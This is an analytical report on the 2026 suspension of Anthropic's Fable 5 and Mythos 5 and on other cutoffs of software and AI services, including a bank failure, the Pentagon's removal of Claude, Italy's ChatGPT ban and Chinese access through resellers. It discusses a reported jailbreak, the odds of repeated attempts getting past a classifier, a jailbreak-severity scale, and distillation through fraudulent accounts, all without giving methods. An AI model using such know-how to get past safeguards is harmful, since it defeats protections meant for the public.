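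The letter did not lift the suspension of Fable 5, so for four days Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while the heavily guarded Fable 5 was still off. This looks backwards if the danger was a hole in the safeguards, but it was much easier to arrange. The government could attach a list of approved organisations to its letter, and Anthropic could give access only to those. Neither could have drawn up such a list for Fable 5's users.

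The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Anthropic promised to re-enable it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and some took only hours. The Japanese firm Classmethod had it working on Amazon's service on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and GitHub announced its return to Copilot the same day in a post copied by traeai (2026). Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers had it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign.

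Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but someone who keeps trying may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones are easier to notice. Anthropic also says that when the classifier misses, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

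The new classifier mostly inconveniences ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it does, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. AInauten's German news digest *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions a drop of about ten points on one benchmark, Apex Sway, compared with June. This is limited evidence, but some drop is likely if a weaker model now answers some of the questions.

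A new usage limit also annoyed subscribers. Anthropic let them use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for a short period, then required them to buy credits. This seems to have been a commercial decision, and Anthropic did not present it as a government request.

Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It said it would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

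With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

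According to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report would score close to zero on the first of these. Officials might well have disputed that in June, but they and Anthropic could at least have tested the claim.

### What customers did

Most customers had an easy alternative because Anthropic's other models remained available. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) reports that Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, switched all its customers' automated agents that ran on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. The post also advertises Cosmic, but the claim is believable because Opus 4.8 came from the same supplier and cost less, and Cosmic had already built its product so that it could change models with a setting. GitHub and APIYI also reminded their customers that they could keep using Opus 4.8.

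The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, compiled OpenRouter's weekly traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Two of the figures below for Anthropic's traffic are its share of OpenRouter's traffic multiplied by the total.

| Week in June 2026 | Fable 5 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
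|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | Not yet released | 24 | 19.1% | About 4.6 |
| 9–15 | On for about three days | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 |
| 16–22 | Off | 32 | 17.7% | About 5.7 |
| 23–29 | Off | 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 |

The post emphasises that Anthropic's market share fell by 3.1 percentage points in two weeks. But its traffic fell by only about 5% from launch week and remained roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 launched. Developers who lost the model seem mostly to have kept using Anthropic's older ones.

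Even the loss of share is hard to attribute to the suspension. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that was popular with programmers, and by the last week of the month the GLM models had 6.7% of OpenRouter's traffic. A good, cheap competitor would have taken some customers from Anthropic anyway. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models also had technical trouble that month. People who use a gateway like OpenRouter can change models very easily, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses do.

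Fable 5 remained a fairly small part of Anthropic's business after it came back. The payments company Ramp tracks firms' spending on AI. In its data, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending a month after launch, according to the investor Tunguz. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of the firms' Anthropic spending in July, according to the programmer Willison, who thinks Fable 5's price put buyers off.

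The organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems may have lost more. Axios wrote that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. These organisations presumably still had Mythos Preview, the April version, since Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected. There is no public information on how much worse Mythos Preview was for their purposes.

### How reversible the withdrawal was

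The suspension stopped access about as well as anyone could hope. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, a product sold worldwide was off, and the cloud companies had cooperated. The suspension also went much further than the order required.

The suspension could not take back what Fable 5 had written for users in its three days on the market, including any vulnerabilities that someone had found with the jailbreak. Anthropic had an unusual advantage because it had stored 30 days of prompts and answers. It could search them for other people who had used the technique, which might show whom to warn. If a China-linked group did have access to Mythos, the suspension also could not take back any code the group had obtained or any model it had trained on Mythos's answers.

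Anthropic and the government also reversed the withdrawal, though not completely. Anthropic had the weights throughout and could have switched the models back on within minutes, but it needed the government's permission, which took 18 days. The restored product was stricter than the original, and some users did not return to it automatically. Cosmic kept its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless the customers chose to switch them back. If the order was a false alarm, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best model, and programmers were left with a lasting nuisance. Those losses are real, but small compared with the harm that a serious flaw in such a model could do.

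These costs were low largely because the models were new. Forrester notes that most large companies had at most tested Fable 5 and had not yet built it into anything important. In Copilot, firms on business plans could not use it until an administrator turned it on. Most users had had three days to try the model and can hardly have come to depend on it, although Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

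It helped just as much that Opus 4.8 was still available. If the order had also covered Opus 4.8, Cosmic would have had to move its customers' agents to an even weaker Claude model or to another company's model. Forrester warns that models behave so differently that such a move requires changes to the software around them. Cosmic's automatic fallback chose another model from the same supplier, so if the order had banned all of Anthropic's models, someone would have had to pick a replacement from another company.

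## What happens to organisations that depend on the service

A customer's losses in a cutoff depend mainly on how long the cutoff lasts and how soon the customer can get something else working. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

Suppose a service is worth v a day to a customer and stops for T days. The customer has a fallback worth w a day, which takes s days to set up. Until the fallback works, the customer loses the full v every day. After that it loses only the difference between the service and the fallback. The total loss is:

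v·min(T, s) + (v − w)·max(0, T − s)

If the cutoff lasts 18 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 did, and v is 100 and w is 90, a customer who can switch in a tenth of a day (about two and a half hours) loses 10 during the switch and 179 over the remaining days, for a total of 189. A customer who needs 180 days to switch loses 1,800, because the service comes back long before the fallback is ready. The slow customer loses nearly ten times as much, even though the service and the fallback were worth the same to both.

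| Switching time | Loss in an 18-day cutoff | Loss in a 180-day cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 189 | 1,809 |
| 7 days | 810 | 2,430 |
| 30 days | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| 180 days | 1,800 | 18,000 |

The quick customer loses about as much in six months without the service as the slow customer loses in 18 days. Switching quickly can also make up for a much worse fallback. If the quick customer's fallback were only half as good as the service, with w at 50, the loss over 18 days would be 905, about half of what the slow customer loses while waiting for a much better fallback. Most customers who lost Fable 5 in June belong in the top row, since they could move to Opus 4.8 almost at once.

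Notice helps only if it is long enough. A customer who spends 30 days' notice switching has 30 fewer days of switching left when the service stops. A customer who needs 180 days to switch would have 150 left, so an 18-day cutoff still costs 1,800.

The model leaves out the cost of setting up a fallback, and the fact that the customer has to decide whether to pay it without knowing T. A firm that needs six months to switch and expects the service back in three weeks should probably wait, but if it guesses wrong it will have wasted those three weeks. The model also assumes that every day without the service is equally bad and that the customer will still be in business at the end, but a bank that can't make payments may not survive that long.

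### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) was a small Dutch bank that had held its licence since 1994. It had financed commodities and shipping and was becoming an online lender to small businesses. About 23,000 people had active accounts with ATB, most of them in the Netherlands and some in Germany. Russia's Alfa Bank owned about 78% of it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU sanctioned several of Alfa Bank's Russian owners, but not Alfa Bank or ATB. The Dutch finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, later explained in written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022) that ATB could in principle keep operating as long as the sanctioned owners got no money from it and had no influence over it. ATB had taken steps to ensure both.

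Britain and the United States went further. Britain listed Alfa Bank on 24 March, and the US listed both Alfa Bank and ATB on 6 April. Each gave firms about 30 days to stop dealing with ATB, so the British deadline was 24 April and the American deadline was 6 May. ATB went bankrupt on 22 April, before either deadline.

Microsoft cut off ATB's staff email soon after the US listing, and Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw the bank's cloud storage, according to *Solvent but bankrupt*, an article in the trade-finance magazine GTR that draws on a report by the bankruptcy trustees. A technology firm that connected ATB to SEPA, the system for transfers in euros, also left. The trustees argued that Microsoft could have taken a month to close the account but stopped serving ATB almost immediately, the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported. The 30 days allowed suppliers to keep serving the bank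 but didn't oblige them to.

Other banks also stopped dealing with ATB. The trustees found that Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS had blocked its accounts and that several of the largest Dutch banks had refused to carry out its payment orders. EU law still allowed European companies to do business with ATB, so the Dutch banks went further than their own country's sanctions required, probably because of their American business.

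This was a serious problem for a savings bank because customers moved money in and out of their ATB savings through current accounts at other banks, and some of those banks no longer processed the transfers. Even with plenty of money, ATB could have been unable to return savers' deposits.

ATB decided to close down in an orderly way, but that still required working systems, staff and suppliers. DNB's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank to Kaag on the day of the bankruptcy, describes parts of the business as practically at a standstill. American software firms had announced they would end essential licences on 6 May, and ATB saw no prospect of quickly finding replacements able and willing to serve it. An attempt to sell the bank failed on the evening of 21 April, and ATB filed for bankruptcy the next day.

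The bank seems to have been solvent. Its assets had fallen from €1.4 billion at the start of the war to about €950 million, partly because nervous customers withdrew their savings. But the Dutch deposit guarantee fund later recovered from the remaining assets everything it had paid out to savers. A Dutch sanctions lawyer told GTR that no Dutch bank had previously gone bankrupt because of sanctions rather than a shortage of money.

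Kaag said the main cause was the loss of operational control, for example over IT systems. Microsoft's share of that loss is harder to determine. Computable wrote that ATB failed when Microsoft and Amazon cut off access to its cloud, but Amazon had only given notice by then. The other banks' refusal to handle payments would probably have caused ATB to fail even if everyone's email had worked.

In the model's terms, ATB's switching time had no limit. The US listing that drove away its suppliers also deterred potential replacements, so more money or better engineers would not have helped much. Customers of a withdrawn AI model are usually in a better position, because the problem is with the model and not with them, and competitors have good reason to take them on. That would change if regulators found the same danger in the competitors' models.

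Even after the bankruptcy, the trustees could not get the bank's emails and files. They needed them to settle its affairs, and possible buyers of its loans needed them too. Microsoft refused access and told the trustees to ask the American authorities for an exemption, which their lawyer expected to take at least six months. The trustees then offered to put a foundation between the bank and its suppliers to hold the data. Amazon agreed to release 44 terabytes, Computable reported, but Microsoft rejected the proposal.

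On 3 May an Amsterdam court ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access and forbade it to destroy any of the data. If it disobeyed, it would owe €10 million a day, up to €100 million. According to Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, the judge thought it unlikely that giving court-appointed trustees access would break the sanctions, and complained that Microsoft would do anything to avoid even the smallest risk to itself. Wessels, who writes about insolvency law, is uneasy about the ruling because it put the account holders' interests first, and he points out that the deposit guarantee covered them anyway.

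The guarantee worked well for savers. It protects up to €100,000 per person, and they could start claiming on the third working day after the bankruptcy. Within a month they had received €641 million, or 95% of the guaranteed deposits, according to DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). The central bank had been preparing since March, and Dutch banks had been paying into the fund for years. Banks also had to keep customer records in a standard format, so DNB could load ATB's file into its payment system within days. More than 200 DNB employees worked on the payout.

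So ATB's savers had a fallback they could switch to in about a week, even though ATB itself had none. The guarantee did not cover about €35 million, which savers with larger balances had to claim from the trustees. The bank's 93 employees in the Netherlands were working for a company that was being wound up.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs an oil refinery at Vadinar in western India and about 6,600 petrol stations. It has about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, and the EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025.

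Microsoft then suspended its services. Employees lost their email and the company data they used every day, and Nayara turned to the Indian firm Rediff so staff could write to each other, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Employees also lost Teams, Microsoft's programme for meetings and messages, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

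The sources disagree about when the cutoff began. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives Monday, apparently 28 July, while readprecedent's *The Nayara Problem* (2026) gives 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because the Delhi High Court was already dealing with Nayara's petition on 28 July, and a petition takes time to write. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, so the cutoff lasted between two and eight days.

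Nayara argued that Microsoft had acted solely on its own reading of the EU sanctions and was denying Nayara access to its own data, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara also said that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. That may well be true, but EU sanctions apply to anyone doing business in the EU, and Microsoft does a lot of business there.

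The court never decided who was right. It formally notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services before the hearing two days later. Nayara then withdrew its petition, and the judge left it free to return to court if the problem recurred (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). WorldECR reported that Nayara described this as an outcome in its favour. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least led Microsoft to restore the services sooner. But Microsoft said that it was also discussing the matter with the EU, which may have reassured it that it could safely continue.

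It is not clear how much the cutoff hurt Nayara. Its lawyers told the court that the cutoff had caused severe operational disruption, but once the services were back, the company said there had been no disruption to business continuity. Each statement served Nayara's interests at the time. The refinery did cut back its operations that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Those problems also resulted from the sanctions, but Microsoft could not have solved them.

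Rediff quickly gave employees a way to send new messages, but it could not give them their old emails and files, which were still on Microsoft's computers. ATB's trustees had the same problem. When a company keeps its records with the supplier, replacing the service and recovering the records can therefore take different amounts of time, and the recovery may depend entirely on the supplier or a judge.

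Two months later, Nayara returned to the same court over another supplier and did much worse, as the court denied it urgent relief. The German company SAP makes Nayara's accounting software, and SAP's Indian subsidiary had suspended services because of the same sanctions. India changed its goods and services tax on 22 September 2025. Nayara said it could no longer issue invoices because only SAP could update the software for the new rules, according to Jha, in *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

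SAP's Indian subsidiary replied that it depended on its German parent and that its officials would be jailed in Germany if it restored the service. It also said it had not released such an update to any customer. If that is true, the cutoff was not the reason Nayara lacked one. The judge refused to issue an urgent order. He said SAP's lawyers had made some valid points and that some things were outside the company's control. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to PTI's *Nayara vs SAP*.

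A court in Delhi can order an Indian subsidiary to act, but that achieves little if the people who would have to do the work are in Germany and would be breaking German law. Accounting software is also much harder to replace than email, because it contains a company's prices, customers and tax rules, and a mistake can make every invoice wrong. The worst trouble from this cutoff came later. According to Nayara, the software became unusable for invoicing when the tax rules changed and nobody could update it. Keeping a copy of a program after its supplier leaves may therefore only delay the need to replace it.

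### The removal of Claude from US military systems

The largest known removal of an AI model from an organisation that relied on it also took place in 2026, but in this case the customer ended the relationship. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

Claude was well established in the military by then. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the military's classified networks, where it worked with Palantir, a company that makes data-analysis software for governments. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Military staff used it to summarise large amounts of intelligence, develop software and automate internal tasks. It was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System,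 which sorts and analyses intelligence.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either, but that a supplier must allow "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, then said there would be a six-month phase-out, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

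The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from military contracts. He said that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The company disputed that reading of the law. Hegseth still wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, to allow a "seamless transition". The formal letter arrived on 4 March, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026).

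The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the order. The military used Claude in its operations there and was still using it in March, after the designation, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). One expert saw this as the clearest sign of how much the Pentagon valued the tool, but it may just show that nothing else was ready. In the first week of a war, an army is unlikely to remove a model that its staff already rely on, whatever it thinks of the supplier.

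People who used Claude at the Pentagon told Capacity that replacing it everywhere could take up to 18 months. Most of that time would go to rebuilding connections to other software, adapting tools, and testing and recertifying every system that depended on the model, rather than to buying a replacement. If they were right, a six-month phase-out would leave some systems without a working replacement for up to a year.

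Some parts of the military expected to manage without Claude sooner. On 20 March, the day Capacity published that estimate, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, but he was describing a policy and did not say they had a replacement. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

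On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked the designation and the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

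By then the six months had run out. On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports the figure in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* but doesn't say what it is 90% of. The last tenth might be a few stubborn offices if Michael was counting users, but if he was counting systems, it might include some that people had put off because they were the hardest to move.

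The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after the deadline. The Korean site iNews24, relaying the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. According to the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), nobody has explained it.

Accounts also differ on when the Maven work moved to other models. Michael said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's account, based on its own sources, suggests a later date. The summary in BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) says the department had been using Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven and has "now" had to move to other models.

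The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Palantir could have changed the main model in the spring or summer and left Claude in some smaller functions until the autumn. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to make the separation look easy, so his word alone does not settle when Maven switched models. If he is right, the military replaced Claude fairly quickly in what was probably its most important use, and many minor uses caused the delay.

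Either way, the Pentagon finished in about seven months, well under half the 18 its users had feared. The users may have been too pessimistic. They may also have meant the time until all of Claude's former tasks were done as well as before, and nobody has reported whether they are.

The Pentagon had an easier time than ATB or Nayara in one respect, because it had set its own deadline and could keep using Claude after missing it. If a supplier had switched the model off on 27 August, the unfinished systems would have had no model for more than five weeks. If Claude had stopped on the day of the order, the military would have lost it one day before a war began.

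However, it might not have gone without a model for the full seven months. The switch took that long with Claude available throughout. A forced switch would probably have been faster and rougher, because people hurry more when the old system no longer works, and a government can shorten its reviews in an emergency.

### Why changing the model was the quick part

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. On a classified network this can take minutes. Finding a willing supplier did not take long either. xAI had received approval for classified work in the week of the order, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

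The approvals were slower because any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could go onto a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". An organisation that skips these reviews may later discover security problems they would have caught. Engineers also had to remove Claude from each connected program separately.

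The software around a model can matter more than the model. An official who uses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription to Claude. The official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, which had no API access, did not let the user build agents, and was not connected to the user's inbox. Claude would also have been slow with those limits. An organisation that has built such connections around one model has to test them all again when it switches to another, and until it does, even an excellent replacement will be much less useful than the old model was.

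The Pentagon's use of Claude was fairly simple in this respect. Kahn described it in March as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not trigger anything in the real world, such as a weapon. An organisation whose agents send payments or change records would have more to check before giving a new model the same permissions.

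Staff habits were also slow to change. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers to check. Most of this knowledge is unwritten, and much of it doesn't apply to the next model. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves, worried that the risk would be slightly higher early in the transition, because staff would be looking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, since they had built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude.

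The number of unnoticed errors can therefore rise even if the new model is better. In an invented example, the old model gets 5% of its summaries wrong and analysts who know it well catch four out of five of those errors, so 1% of summaries go out with a mistake. The new model gets only 4% wrong, but the analysts don't yet know where to look and catch only two out of five, so 2.4% go out with a mistake. The new model would have to get no more than about 1.7% of its summaries wrong to match the old one in its first week.

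The analysts will get better with practice, so this problem is temporary. But it is worse if the old model disappeared without warning, because people are already behind with their work and have less time to check. In the loss formula, w would start low and rise over some weeks. If the start is bad enough, w could even be negative, because an intelligence unit might be better off with no summaries for a few days than with wrong ones that everybody believes. There are no published figures on errors during the Pentagon's change of models, so we don't know whether Kahn's worry came true.

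AI models improve so quickly that a customer who takes seven months to switch may well end up with a better model than the one it lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He was not a neutral judge, and he was comparing newly released models with one that the department had been trying to get rid of since February. If the replacement is better, w is greater than v in the formula, and each day after the switch makes up for some of the earlier loss.

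Michael also said that, apart from the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because another company might take the lead at any time. Using several models also makes switching faster, because some approvals and connections are already in place and staff know the mistakes that more than one model makes. It costs more in ordinary times, since somebody has to keep every model approved and working, and an organisation has to start paying for that before it knows whether there will be a cutoff.

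## How individual users respond to losing access

An individual can react to a cutoff much faster than a bank or a defence ministry. Someone who loses a chatbot can start using a competitor's within minutes, look for a way to regain access, or join a campaign to bring the old one back, but many people just wait.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, a day after announcing the ban, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, once OpenAI had answered its concerns. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because Italians lost access overnight for reasons unrelated to how they were using the program, while people in neighbouring countries kept it.

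The first results came out while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian programmers with 6,407 in Austria and France, using their public GitHub activity. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. They measured how much the Italians' chance of publishing a release changed after the ban, then subtracted the change in the other two countries so that anything affecting all three equally would cancel out.

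On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile were about 50% less likely to publish a release. Over the next three working days the difference disappeared. Those who listed no organisation showed no clear change at any point.

Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, measured on an index from 0 to 100, rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of part of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost some time finding a workaround and then carried on as before.

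That may be right, but the fall in releases rests on very few people. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, and on a normal day about 2.4% of such users, or roughly 23 people, published a release. Halving that leaves about a dozen fewer releases a day for two days. The same programmers' total activity did not clearly change.

The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and counted more kinds of work over four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not fall, but the Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests). About 1.4% of programmers normally closed an issue on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by about a third.

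Less experienced programmers, meaning those with newer accounts, seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners code with errors they could not recognise, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted them.

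*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same ban, reports contrasting results. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. The Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity. Both studies' findings about beginners could be true if beginners get more done for a few days by sticking to what they know, then run into problems they can't solve alone. But the studies also use different countries and measures, so their findings may simply conflict.

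Neither team knew which programmers had been using ChatGPT, so their averages include many people who lost nothing. If a third of the developers had used it, a 6.4% average fall would mean an average fall of about 19% among those users. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that the ban was short and that some developers may have evaded it. Alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard also remained available. The studies are therefore good evidence that losing one new tool among several did little harm in 2023, but weak evidence about losing a tool that people have relied on for years.

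Searches for workarounds don't show how many people got round the ban, because someone who searches may not find one that works. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid workaround tools on their machines and networks, so people probably used them more at home than at work.

### Waiting for the model to return

More recent evidence comes from outages, when everybody loses a model for a few hours. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 AI outages from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade cryptocurrency. The blockchain records both new programs and the trades they make, so Wu could study the creation of programs separately from their trading.

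On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level, and it was still at 66% two days later. On the third day it rose to 123%, as if people were catching up, but the margin of error runs from 90% to 169%, so this could be chance. Programs already running mostly kept trading at their normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall, and Wu could not establish why.

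Withdrawing an AI model for safety reasons delays new harmful programs, but programs that people have already written with it keep running because they don't need the model.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study from South Korea, gives some idea of what people do while they wait. Ten heavy users, most of them students, were asked to go four working days without AI and keep a diary. They postponed some tasks, dropped others and lowered their standards. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. An undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Several participants also felt that the work they did without AI was more their own.

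Participants in the study knew they would have AI back on the fifth day. One said she had been putting things off and should start on them now that the study was over. Waiting is sensible in a temporary outage, but someone who has lost a model for good has to find another way to do the work or give it up.

### China: rivals and resellers

OpenAI does not officially offer its models in mainland China, but before 2024 it had enforced the restriction only lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*. Chinese developers had built products on its API. In late June 2024, OpenAI told them it had noticed traffic from an unsupported region and would block it from 9 July, about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024).

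Nearly ten Chinese developers quickly offered to move OpenAI's customers over at a discount, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Baidu promised 50 million free tokens, enough for 50,000 questions in an app that uses 1,000 tokens per question, plus extra tokens to match whatever credit a customer had left with OpenAI. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, set up a "Special Migration Program" and told developers that its GLM model matched OpenAI's products, Daily Sabah (2024) reported.

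Users can switch faster when a new supplier offers to pay some of the cost and help with the work. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, expected the block to affect developers most. Developers also had the strongest reason to leave, because a company can hardly build its product on a supplier that has promised to block it. China's domestic models were good enough by then to make switching realistic, but it is unknown how many developers moved.

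Anthropic has never opened Claude to users in mainland China, but Chinese companies reached it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to stop this by barring any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the firms might distill its models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first of its kind announced publicly by a major American AI firm and said it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

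Some large Chinese firms apparently kept their access. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Ant's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through workarounds, according to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026). Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also names ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and says Anthropic had stepped up its efforts to detect such use.

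In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it, according to *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude's account bans (袁, 2026). In June it accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a similar campaign.

People without a foreign subsidiary can buy access from a reseller. *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (The Information) cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were resellers. *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) describes rapid growth in the trade. Its size is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline and "over 10,800" in its summary, though even the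 lower figure suggests an established industry.

Some of the demand comes from people who already get around the Chinese government's own blocks. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people for *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*. More than half used paid services to reach blocked sites, and they listed access to ChatGPT among their reasons. Respondents to such a survey are probably keener on these tools than most Chinese internet users, but they already have the means to reach an American chatbot, so they need little extra effort to get around a new restriction.

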